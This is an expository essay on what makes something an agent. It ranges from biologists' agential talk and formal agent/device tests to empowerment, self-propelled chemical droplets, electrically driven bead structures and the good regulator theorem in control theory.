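Biologists often take something like the intentional stance. They say, for example, that a cactus grows spines as a strategy for keeping animals from eating it, although nobody thinks it weighs its options. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking" and asks whether it reflects facts about organisms or only a human habit of seeing minds everywhere. Okasha's answer is "a bit of both", according to Wilson's review of his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*.

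Okasha thinks biologists are justified in talking this way when an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and leaving offspring). Some flowering plants lack this unity in one respect, because genes in their mitochondria, which are parts of their cells, make them unable to produce pollen. Plants usually pass these genes on through seeds and not through pollen, so the genes can spread even if losing the pollen is bad for the plant. We can sensibly treat this sterility as a goal of the genes, but not of the plant.

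Okasha also distinguishes between treating the products of natural selection as agents and treating natural selection itself as one. He thinks the first is often justified, but the second tends to overreach and cause confusion.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose tells us less about what counts as an agent than Okasha suggests. One could say that the plant puts up with its sterility, much as a person puts up with a bad habit. People also have conflicting aims and are still agents. If unity comes in degrees, Okasha needs to say how much an agent must have. Requiring unity still explains why "the cactus protects itself" seems more apt than "the plant wants to be sterile", but it doesn't draw a sharp boundary between agents and other things.

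Even when this way of talking is justified, the justification is usually not psychological. The spines evolved because they protect the cactus, whether or not the cactus wants anything. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha distinguishes organisms that are agents from organisms that only act as if they were. He warns that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about.

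The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco goes further in the same essay. He regards talk of an organism's decisions as just a convenient, compact way to refer to the mechanism that determines its behaviour. Dennett could agree with nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because for him a compact description that predicts well refers to something real. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco has criticised, replies that the agency of organisms is physical, that biologists can test it, and that it involves no conscious desire. The most useful evidence would be a successful prediction that biologists would have missed if they had not thought of organisms as agents.

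### Two engineering definitions

Russell and Norvig's textbook definition also refers to an observer, since it covers anything that someone "can" view as perceiving and acting. Rickard (2023) explains in *Norvig's Agent Definition* that their simplest kind of agent responds to its current input by fixed rules and has no concept of the future. A thermostat would qualify. A definition this broad does little harm in a textbook for people who want to design programs, but it doesn't help much in deciding which things are agents.

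In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) sought a definition that would distinguish software agents from ordinary programs. They require an agent to act so as to affect what it senses in the future. The output of a program that converts colour photographs to black and white normally has no effect on its next input, whereas a thermostat controls heating that changes the temperature it later registers.

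This requirement mentions the future, but it needn't involve anticipation. "So as to" could mean that the system acts in order to change what it will sense, in which case something in the system presumably has to connect the action with that result. It could also mean just that the action has this effect, as the thermostat's does. On this weaker reading, a feedback loop is enough to meet the requirement, but not to make something an agent, because Franklin and Graesser also require an agent to pursue its own agenda over time.

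### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They call a system a device if it is best described by listing its responses to its inputs, and an agent if it is best described as pursuing a goal. They use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out which is more likely.

A small invented case shows how the calculation works. An animal on a grid can step up, down, left or right, and it takes ten steps to the right, straight towards some food. Suppose that an animal seeking the food would take each of these steps with probability 0.9, because it sometimes makes mistakes. An animal moving at random would take each with probability 0.25. The ratio between the probabilities of all ten steps is:

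(0.9 / 0.25)<sup>10</sup> = 3.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 366,000

The ten steps are therefore about 366,000 times more probable if the animal is seeking the food than if it is moving at random. But random movement is a weak alternative. A device that steps to the right with probability 0.9, wherever the food is, would produce the ten steps with the same probability as the food-seeker, a ratio of 1.

To tell them apart, someone has to move the food, say to the animal's left. A food-seeker will now step left with probability 0.9. The device will still step right with probability 0.9, and will step in each of the other three directions with probability of about 0.033. Each step to the left is 27 times more probable for a food-seeker than for the device, and after three of them the ratio is nearly 20,000.

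Orseau and colleagues compare a whole range of agents with a whole range of devices. If they consider agents and devices equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is:

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

M<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and M<sub>d</sub> is the same average for the devices. The test used a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device's next step depended on its last step and what was in the square in front of it.

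| What the triangle did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92% |

A simple rule about turning predicts the wall-follower's path better than any of the four goals does. Avoiding walls, which might seem to be its goal, isn't one of the four, so the result depends partly on which goals Orseau and colleagues chose to include. They accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

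This account also allows an agent to be entirely reactive. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could play well by responding to the current position without searching through future moves. Fully describing how it responds would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. That part of AlphaGo would therefore count as an agent even though it doesn't plan.

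### What if the action had a different effect?

Moving the food helped because it showed what the animal would do in a different situation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also relies on changes of this kind, defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' method goes wrong because it considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, one could describe it as doing the best possible job of stopping the water. But the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. They add that the method has little evidence to use when a system makes only one simple choice, because no description in terms of goals could be much shorter than the choice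 itself.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice then gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only a quarter of the time, the two chances swap, and the mouse should set off to the left to slide to the right. If it learns to do this, its choice depends on what the choice leads to, and it passes the test.

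The mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. If where it ended up no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

A thermostat fails the test because, like the one miswired to an air conditioner, it would keep turning on its heater even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

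This locates the agent well in the case of the toy boat. If a fault reversed the rudder, the child would soon steer the other way, while the boat would keep responding to the radio as before. It is less satisfying for organisms. If dropping leaves stopped protecting trees from frost, each tree would probably keep dropping them, and only natural selection would change this, over many generations. By the same reasoning as for the thermostat, the agent would be the tree together with natural selection, but Okasha warns against treating natural selection as an agent.

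The test also requires the system to have a chance to learn about the change. If an electrician secretly rewires a person's light switch, that person will still press it in the usual way the first time. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn about the ice over repeated trials. It might then anticipate the slide, or it might just stop choosing a direction that no longer worked. Either would pass, so the test doesn't require an internal prediction.

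*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a paper inspired by this one, objects that the result depends on how one writes the model. If the model has separate variables for the slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's rule for choosing, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent. If the model leaves them out, the procedure finds none, though the situation is essentially the same. The later paper avoids the problem by using ordinary causal models, and it measures goal-directedness by degree instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents.

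### Frames of reference

Kenton and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent except relative to a frame of reference, which consists of four choices:

- **A boundary between the system and its surroundings.** When someone feels their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
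- **A set of causal variables.** These determine whether the system counts as the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its flapping.
- **A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.** Without one, a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
- **A standard for which changes count as adaptation.** A program may follow one fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs. It adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

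The choice about goals is the hardest to avoid, because behaviour alone can't determine what a system is trying to do. Researchers who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour have long known that a goal on which every outcome is worth zero fits anything the system does. They therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

Abel and colleagues start from the conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues, who would object to treating the boundary as a choice because they hold that an agent's own organisation determines what belongs to it. Abel and colleagues answer that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that their argument doesn't rest on this choice alone.

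Abel and colleagues argue that in nearly all cases, whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on an arbitrary reference point, and that many systems count as adaptive in one frame but not in another. They have shown that judgements of agency involve choices, but it doesn't follow that all choices are equally reasonable. It is hard to think of a sensible frame in which a falling rock is an agent and a dog running after a ball is not. The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame of reference to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

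They also leave open how to choose a frame. One of their suggestions is to prefer frames that help us predict and explain, which brings them back to Dennett.

### Does the observer have to come first?

Somebody has to take the intentional stance, compare the hypotheses or choose the frame, and that somebody already seems to be an agent. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post on Dennett, assumes that only rational agents can use the stance. If things were agents because somebody described them as agents, the first agent would have needed an earlier agent to describe it. Barandiaran and colleagues used the same kind of regress to argue against the idea that observers decide where an agent begins and ends.

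Dennett's account of patterns provides a good reply. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and an animal could likewise be predictable from the intentional stance before there was anyone to predict it. The first agent therefore didn't need an observer. Making the comparison may not require an agent either. Orseau and colleagues wrote their method for what they call a mechanical observer, and a computer can do the arithmetic whether or not it is an agent.

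*Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests instead that we know our own beliefs and desires because parts of our minds take the intentional stance towards other parts. This might explain how people come to see themselves as agents, but it doesn't stop the regress by itself, because one could ask whether the interpreting part is an agent too.

Dennett's reply works best when describing something as an agent is far better than describing it any other way, as it is for people and dogs. When two descriptions are about equally good, as they are for the thermostat, he leaves the choice to the observer, so whether the thermostat is an agent does depend on someone who is already an agent. This needn't start a regress, because people are clearly agents whether or not anyone describes them that way, and they can then decide how to describe thermostats. But someone who calls a thermostat an agent may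 only be expressing a preference between the two descriptions.

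## Can a chemical process be an agent?

If bacteria are agents, then some chemical processes are agents, because chemical reactions build a bacterium and drive its swimming. It is harder to say how simple such a process could be.

A process alters its own situation only if its effects change what happens to it next. This is common even in things few people would call agents, such as a stream that cuts a channel which then holds it in place. So it also matters whether the process could have responded differently in the same surroundings, and whether its response depends on how well it is keeping itself going.

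### Counting what a system could do

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of how much difference a system's actions can make to it. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the greatest amount of information that a system's choice of action can carry about what the system senses afterwards. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the motive with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. The formula is:

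E = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A<sub>t</sub>; S<sub>t+1</sub>), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A<sub>t</sub> is the system's action at time t, and S<sub>t+1</sub> is the state of its sensors one step later. H(S) is the uncertainty about what the system will sense, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I, is the information that the action gives us about what the system will sense. It depends on p(a), the probability of each action, and "max" means that we choose these probabilities to make I as large as possible. Empowerment therefore measures what a system could do, regardless of what it actually does, so someone who sits all day in an unlocked room has more of it than someone who does the same in a locked room.

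If every action has one certain result, H(S | A) is zero and the formula becomes much simpler:

E = log<sub>2</sub>(number of different sensor states the system can reach)

Suppose a system on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and senses only which square it is on.

| Where the system is | Squares it can reach in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
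| In a corner, where two of the moves run into walls | 3 | log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Walled in on all four sides | 1 | log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits |

Over two steps in the open, the system has 25 sequences of actions but can reach only 13 squares, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or about 3.70 bits. If the grid were so slippery that the system slid at random whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero however much it moved, because knowing its actions wouldn't help us predict where it ended up.

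Empowerment leaves out norms because it counts options without ranking them. Over one step, a room with doors to a kitchen and a lift shaft gives someone as much empowerment as a room with doors to a kitchen and a garden. Looking further ahead helps distinguish the two rooms, since falling down the shaft would end the person's options, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. But a salmon on its last journey upriver gives up all its later options and still seems to be acting.

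Empowerment also leaves out individuality, because someone has to decide what counts as the system's actions and sensors before calculating it. A dam's sluice gate and a water gauge downstream would have some empowerment if we treated the gate as the means of acting and the gauge as the sensor, but together they aren't an agent. In the version in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the modeller also chooses which parts of the future state count when measuring the agent's control.

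Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, tried to measure individuality instead of assuming it. Their model has a sensor, a motor and an environment, which influence one another in a loop, plus an extra connection from the motor back to the sensor. They calculated how strongly each group of parts works as a single whole. When the extra connection was weak, the most unified group was all three parts, so nothing stood apart from its environment. When it was strong, the most unified group was the sensor and motor, which then barely responded to the environment. At intermediate strengths, the boundary moved back and forth, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest that an agent does this when it opens and closes its coupling with its surroundings. Their measure still doesn't account for norms, and they themselves chose the task they gave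 the model, which was to stay in the light.

### The candle flame

The first reason to count a candle flame as an agent is that, like a bacterium, it lasts only while some process keeps rebuilding it. Egbert (2021) points out in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* that such a process has a rate, so the structure it maintains can do well or badly, whereas a rock is either there or not. The flame also keeps itself supplied with wax and air, and it trims its own wick, because a braided wick curls over as it burns and the flame consumes the end.

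The case against calling a flame an agent is that it has only one response. It burns whatever fuel reaches it with whatever air is there. In a draught it leans and flickers, but nothing in it selects leaning over another response that might protect it better. When the wax runs low, it can't do anything else. Treating the flame's height as its action doesn't give it empowerment, because the height depends on the supply of fuel and air. Anyone who wanted to set the height would have to act on the flame by changing that supply. The flame also doesn't build what it depends on. It uses up a wick that a candle maker braided to make it curl.

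The case against seems stronger, and it also applies to fires that travel. Each part of a grass fire's edge burns what will burn and goes out where nothing will. The fire therefore spreads towards dry grass and goes round wet patches, which looks a little like searching for food. This makes movement towards fuel weak evidence of agency. That matters for the laboratory systems that chemists have compared with living things, because moving towards what sustains them is usually the most impressive thing they do.

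### Droplets that swim

The chemist Martin Hanczyc and others have made oil droplets that swim with no moving parts. As Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, describes them, one kind consists of nitrobenzene, an oil, with oleic anhydride dissolved in it as fuel. The droplet swims in alkaline water as follows:

1. At the droplet's surface, water splits the oleic anhydride into soap-like molecules, which change the surface tension.
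2. If the reaction runs slightly faster on one side, the tension becomes uneven. The surface then flows, and the flow pushes the droplet through the water.
3. The flow inside the droplet brings fresh fuel to the surface, which keeps the reaction going.
4. The reaction makes the nearby water less alkaline. The droplet moves away from this waste and towards more alkaline water, where the reaction runs faster.

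Such a droplet swims for minutes or hours, until it runs out of fuel or too much waste builds up. Chemists can also put the fuel in the water and a catalyst in the droplet. In Scientific American's *Oil droplets mimic early life*, Hanczyc says these droplets keep moving "as long as you feed them."

Hanczyc and Ikegami (2010), in *Chemical basis for minimal cognition*, argue that the droplets couple sensing with movement and that their feedback loops could be a basis for self-regulation. Egbert notes that this work has led to talk of a basic form of autonomous agency. But Ball (2023) reports in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that Moreno denies self-propelled nonliving particles are true agents, because they have no goals.

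Some swimming droplets are easy to rule out as agents. Lagzi and colleagues made droplets of a different oil that moved through a maze by following a gradient in acidity. No reaction drives these droplets. The experimenters' gradient pulls each droplet along, and the droplet stops when the gradient ends. Hanczyc compares this kind of movement to "a ball rolling down a hill". He and his colleagues have used droplets that follow salt gradients to carry a chemical cargo through a complicated maze, and have shown that the droplets follow the stronger of two gradients. Following the stronger gradient doesn't require agency, since a ball on a ridge will also roll down the steeper side.

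The droplet that carries its own fuel is a better candidate for an agent because its reaction creates the gradient it follows. But a drop of oil in water doesn't need a reaction to persist. Egbert therefore argues that if anything here preserves itself, it is the combination of the reaction, the surface flow and the movement. He built a computer model to test whether this combination preserves itself.

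The simulated droplet is 2 mm across and sits in a dish 20 mm across. On its surface, a fuel P reacts with an alkaline substance H to make two molecules of a surface-active product A:

P + H → 2A

In the first experiment, the droplet carried a fixed supply of P, and H was concentrated in one part of the dish. The droplet moved towards the H, as real droplets do, but used up its P and stopped before it got there. When Egbert held it still, the reaction ran more slowly and lasted longer. The moving and stationary droplets made the same total amount of A, because each unit of P yields two units of A however fast it reacts. Swimming therefore didn't benefit the reaction and only made it end sooner.

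In the second experiment, the droplet could also pick up P from the water. The areas richest in P and H were 3 mm apart, and the droplet went back and forth between them. Near the P, it had plenty of fuel but little H, so the reaction ran faster on the side facing the H and the droplet moved that way. Near the H, the reverse happened. In the third experiment, Egbert made the droplet absorb P more slowly, and it came to rest closer to the P. Nobody had programmed these movements, which followed from whatever was limiting the reaction.

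Egbert calls this adaptive self-preservation. "Adaptive" seems right, because the same droplet in the same dish would move differently if it needed something different, which a flame can't do. "Self-preservation" is more doubtful. A droplet that could refuel kept reacting even when held still, just more slowly. And when droplets could deplete their surroundings, the moving one eventually ran short of P, separated from the rest by water it had already depleted. The experiments give better evidence that moving speeds up the reaction than that it makes the reaction last.

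Chemists have built a laboratory system with a similar loop. In *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion*, Babu, Scanes and colleagues (2021) mixed two chemicals that react to form a lipid. The lipid gathers into tiny clusters that help the two chemicals meet, so it speeds up its own production. They then added droplets of octanol, an oil that takes no part in the reaction. The droplets began to move towards the areas where lipid was forming once there was enough of it (about 28 millimoles per litre for droplets 0.05 mm across). Their movement stirred the mixture, and lipid formed substantially faster than without droplets.

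As a control, they used droplets of hexanol, which don't move, and these sped up the reaction only slightly. The control isn't perfect, because hexanol droplets also dissolve within about 20 minutes. Still, the result makes it likely that the reaction drives the movement and the movement speeds up the reaction. But no single thing in the system both steers and benefits. The droplets that move shrink as the lipid carries their octanol away, and the lipid that benefits is spread through the whole mixture. Babu and colleagues describe a coupling between chemistry and movement and don't call it agency.

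### Beads that move to keep a current flowing

The most lifelike of these systems involves electricity instead of a chemical reaction. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 mm across, in a 15 cm dish of oil. They applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts between an electrode 4 cm above the oil and a metal ring in the dish. The beads gathered into strings until one string touched the ring. They then formed a branching tree that swayed from side to side and carried the current. If the experimenters switched off the voltage, the tree fell apart.

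Kondepudi and colleagues then interfered with the tree in several ways:

- They confined its base between two plastic gates where less current flowed. When they opened a gate, the tree moved to a place where it carried more.
- They let it settle and then tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which shifted the tree. It moved back.
- They coated part of the ring so that it conducted badly. The tree moved up to the edge of the coating and then backed away.
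- They broke off branches. The beads rejoined, sometimes in a different shape, and the current returned to its earlier level.

They summarise all this as a tendency to increase the rate at which the system produces entropy:

Σ = V I / T

V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. With 26,000 volts, 50 millionths of an ampere and a temperature of 295 kelvin, Σ is 1.3 watts divided by 295 kelvin, or about 0.0044 watts per kelvin. The voltage and temperature hardly change during a trial, so "the tree increases its entropy production" and "the tree moves to where more current flows" describe the same observation. Kondepudi and colleagues accept that they could have used the current instead. They also point out that entropy production doesn't always increase. An ordinary resistor at a constant voltage heats up, which raises its resistance and lowers its entropy production.

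Newer experiments make it less clear what such a structure would be seeking. In *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), silver particles in an electric field also form conducting chains. At first, entropy production in the sample rises to a maximum. If the chains go on developing, the current continues to rise, but entropy production in the sample falls, because the supply circuit now gives off most of the heat. A simple circuit with a 10-volt supply and a resistance of 1,000 ohms in the supply wires has the same pattern:

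| Resistance of the sample | Power released in the sample | Power released in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ohms | 25 milliwatts | 50 milliwatts |
| 250 ohms | 16 milliwatts | 80 milliwatts |

If the energy released in the silver chains were their food, they would be growing past the point where they were best fed. An animal that did this would be making a mistake, but it is hard to see why it would be a mistake for the chains.

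Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, describe the bead trees as foraging and call the system a "missing link" between simpler structures and organisms, though they say it isn't alive. They argue that its function comes from within, unlike a machine's. They report similar behaviour in floating pellets of benzoquinone, which push themselves across water as they dissolve. The pellets form flocks that tend to move to cleaner water, where they dissolve faster. "Foraging" is an odd word for this behaviour, because it uses up the pellets.

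De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, reproduced the trees' swaying with a model that contains only electromagnetic forces. This weakens the argument that we need to attribute a goal to the beads to explain their movement. It doesn't by itself rule out agency, since a bacterium's swimming also has a physical explanation.

### Steering by metabolism

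Bacteria are usually thought to find food with sensors that detect particular chemicals. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated cells without such sensors. Each cell's metabolism consists of a molecule that speeds up its own production from a material and a source of energy, and that decays if either runs out. The cell runs and tumbles as *E. coli* does, and the more of the molecule it contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A cell with a slow metabolism therefore keeps running and leaves, while one with a fast metabolism tumbles on the spot.

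This simple rule lets the cell respond to the combined effect of everything around it. The cell can also respond suitably to a food that none of its ancestors ever met, because the rule depends only on whether the food speeds up its metabolism. Some real bacteria do something similar. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractive chemical stops the bacterium from moving towards that chemical but not towards others.

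The simulated cell changes its situation to suit itself without anticipating anything, since it responds only to its present condition. So a cell that steers only by its metabolism can't avoid a poison until the poison has begun to harm it. In a later model, described in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013), steering by metabolism alone failed to prolong survival in some situations, and steering by the environment alone failed in others. A simple switch between the two methods was enough to combine them.

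The modellers wrote the rule that connects metabolism to tumbling. If they had reversed it, the cells would have run away from food and died. Shirt-Ediss, Ferrero-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies*, studied how useful regulation could arise without anyone writing it in. They simulated protocells, which are cell-like compartments simpler than any living cell, in a tank with a steady flow through it. The amount p of each type changes at this rate:

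dp/dt = p(gλ − μ)

Here μ is the rate at which the flow washes protocells out. λ is the value of the nutrients a protocell takes in, minus the value it uses up maintaining itself and its enzymes, and g converts λ into growth. A type can spread only if gλ is greater than μ. Maintaining an enzyme for an absent nutrient only lowers λ, so a protocell that makes the enzyme only when the nutrient arrives has an advantage if it can respond fast enough.

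Each protocell also had a small network that could adjust the protocell's enzymes according to the nutrients outside and the enzymes already inside. The network started switched off, but chance variations when protocells divided could switch it on and alter it. Some lineages came to regulate their enzymes much as *E. coli* does when milk sugar appears. Shirt-Ediss and colleagues regard regulation of outward behaviour as a basic requirement for the first adaptive agents. Their result supports the idea that selection would favour regulation once it appeared. However, they assume that protocells can already grow and divide, and they leave open which chemicals would act as the network.

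### What a laboratory would have to show

The systems differ widely on the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

| System | Is it an individual that produces itself? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does it have its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Weakly, since it renews itself but builds no parts | Weakly, since it draws in air but has only one response | Weakly, since it can burn well or badly but doesn't respond to the difference |
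| Droplet in a maze | No | No, the outside gradient is | No |
| Droplet carrying its own fuel | No, the oil lasts without the reaction | Yes | Doubtful, since swimming burns the reaction out sooner |
| Simulated droplet that refuels | Partly, since the reaction, flow and movement support one another | Yes | Yes, if a faster reaction counts as success |
| Octanol droplets and lipid | Partly, since the lipid helps to make itself but has no boundary | Partly, since the reaction moves the droplets | Doubtful |
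| Tree of beads | Partly, since the current arranges the beads but doesn't make them | Partly, since its position affects the current | Doubtful |
| Simulated cell steered by metabolism | Partly, since it makes its own catalyst but the modellers supply its body | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated evolving protocells | Assumed | Yes, by changing what they take in | Yes, if growing faster than the flow counts as success |

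The best results are in simulations, where the modeller can assume whatever chemistry hasn't yet achieved. To demonstrate minimal agency in the laboratory, chemists would have to show several things about one and the same system:

1. It produces or repairs something it depends on, such as its boundary or a catalyst. When they stop the reaction, that part should decay.
2. Its response depends on its own state as well as its surroundings. Of two samples in identical water, one short of fuel and the other short of alkali, each should move towards what it lacks.
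3. The response helps it last. They would have to compare samples that move freely with samples that they hold still and samples that they drag along another one's path, and measure how long each reaction lasts as well as how fast it runs.
4. The response follows the need. If they alter the reaction so that it depends on a different substance, the system should start moving towards that substance.

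The fourth test is stricter than agency requires. A bacterium that uses its sensors to swim towards something it can't digest would fail it, but most people who call bacteria agents would still say it was acting. With a droplet, though, little else would show that the goal belongs to the system and not to the person describing it, so passing this test would be valuable evidence.

None of the laboratory systems described here passes all four tests, and some researchers would ask for more. Kauffman would also require a system to reproduce and to carry out a work cycle. López-Díaz and Gershenson would want it to score on their anticipatory index, since a droplet could pass all four tests without anticipating anything, by responding only to what it lacks now.

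## Does successful control require prediction?

Some control theorists have argued that a system can't control its situation well unless it contains a model of what it is dealing with. If they are right, and if containing a model is a way of anticipating, then any system that controls its situation well also anticipates what comes next.

### A kitchen with an oven

Suppose a kitchen stays at the desired temperature until someone turns on an oven. Let x be the number of degrees by which the kitchen is too warm. It changes at this rate:

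dx/dt = −ax + u + d

Here d is the oven's heating effect in degrees per hour, u is the effect of a cooler, and a measures how fast excess heat leaks away. If a is 1, d is 10 and the cooler is off, the temperature stops rising when it is 10 degrees too high, because the leak then balances the oven's heating.

Now let the cooler work harder the warmer the kitchen gets, so that u = −Kx. The temperature settles when −ax − Kx + d = 0, which gives:

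x = d / (a + K)

With K = 9, the kitchen ends up 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 degree too warm. Raising K to 99 reduces the error to 0.1 degrees, but no value of K removes it, because at exactly the right temperature the cooler would stop while the oven kept heating the kitchen.

Engineers remove the remaining error with integral action, which adds up past errors:

u = −Kx − z, where dz/dt = Lx

As long as the kitchen is too warm, z grows and the cooler works harder. The system can settle only when x is zero and z equals d, which is 10. With K = 9 and L = 16, the kitchen gets about 0.8 degrees too warm 14 minutes after someone turns on the oven, and after two hours it is only 0.03 degrees too warm.

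This controller does not forecast, because z depends only on past errors. When someone turns off the oven, the cooler at first keeps cooling as if the oven were still on, and the kitchen gets about 0.8 degrees too cold before z falls.

Integral action also needs an error to start with. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call control by error primitive and contrast it with control by cause. A cow's brain controls by error when it responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver generate more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect it, and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. This control by cause is better, and it prevents the error. But it responds to a present signal, so it requires only built-in anticipation, like the tree's response to shorter days.

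### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's title makes a much bolder claim, which became a slogan of cybernetics. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and H is 0 if the outcome is always the same. Suppose mornings in a greenhouse are cold, mild or hot equally often, and the right responses are heating, doing nothing and cooling, respectively. A regulator that always responds correctly gets the same temperature every morning, so H is 0. If it also heats on half of the mild mornings, chosen at random, the greenhouse will be too hot on one morning in six, and H will be about 0.65 bits.

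Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators takes just one action in each state. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. It could always take the action whose outcome is more common overall. Outcomes would then vary less, so the regulator wasn't as successful as possible.
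2. If the two actions have the same outcome, choosing between them at random is an unnecessary complication. The simplest regulator always takes the same one.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system if it follows a rule that assigns one action to each state. They admit that a needlessly complex regulator may be just as successful without being a model, so "every" in the title is too strong even by their own account.

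The word "model" is a bigger problem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule may assign the same action to every state. If the greenhouse had walls so thick that its temperature never changed, the best rule would be to do nothing in any weather, and it would be odd to call that a model of the weather. The theorem also ignores what the outcome is, so a thermostat that reliably kept a living room at 350°F would count as successful.

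John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't need to infer the state from anything else. One reader of the first post objected that a thermostat senses only the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather. Conant and Ashby had argued that their theorem covers this case too, because the disturbance's effects still give the regulator information about it.

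The theorem's rule connects the present state with the present action, so a regulator could follow it perfectly without any information about what comes next. The theorem therefore does not show that control requires prediction, whoever is right about thermostats.

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator would need a model. A scout, for example, might look over a valley in the morning and learn only in the evening whether the party wants water, shelter or a way through. The scout wants to take as few notes as possible but still give the best possible advice on any of these. Wentworth proves that under such conditions the notes must be equivalent to the probabilities that the scout should assign to the possible states of the valley after seeing it. Leaving out any of this information would lead to bad advice on some request, and adding more would make the notes longer than necessary.

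This is a much better argument for models, but it applies only to a system that has to store information for a choice among many tasks. The controller in the kitchen has one task and gets its information when it needs it.

### The internal model principle

Engineers nevertheless describe the integral controller as containing a model. They rely on the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for a large class of systems in the 1970s. Sontag explains in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that a system that always recovers from disturbances of a certain kind must contain a part that could generate every disturbance of that kind. He describes the principle as a template for many theorems, each with its own assumptions, rather than a single theorem.

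A constant disturbance w obeys the equation dw/dt = 0. In the kitchen, z changes at the rate Lx, so dz/dt = 0 as well once the error is gone. Then z can stay at 10 or any other value, so it can match any constant disturbance. The controller's model of the oven consists only of this number, which stays constant until an error changes it.

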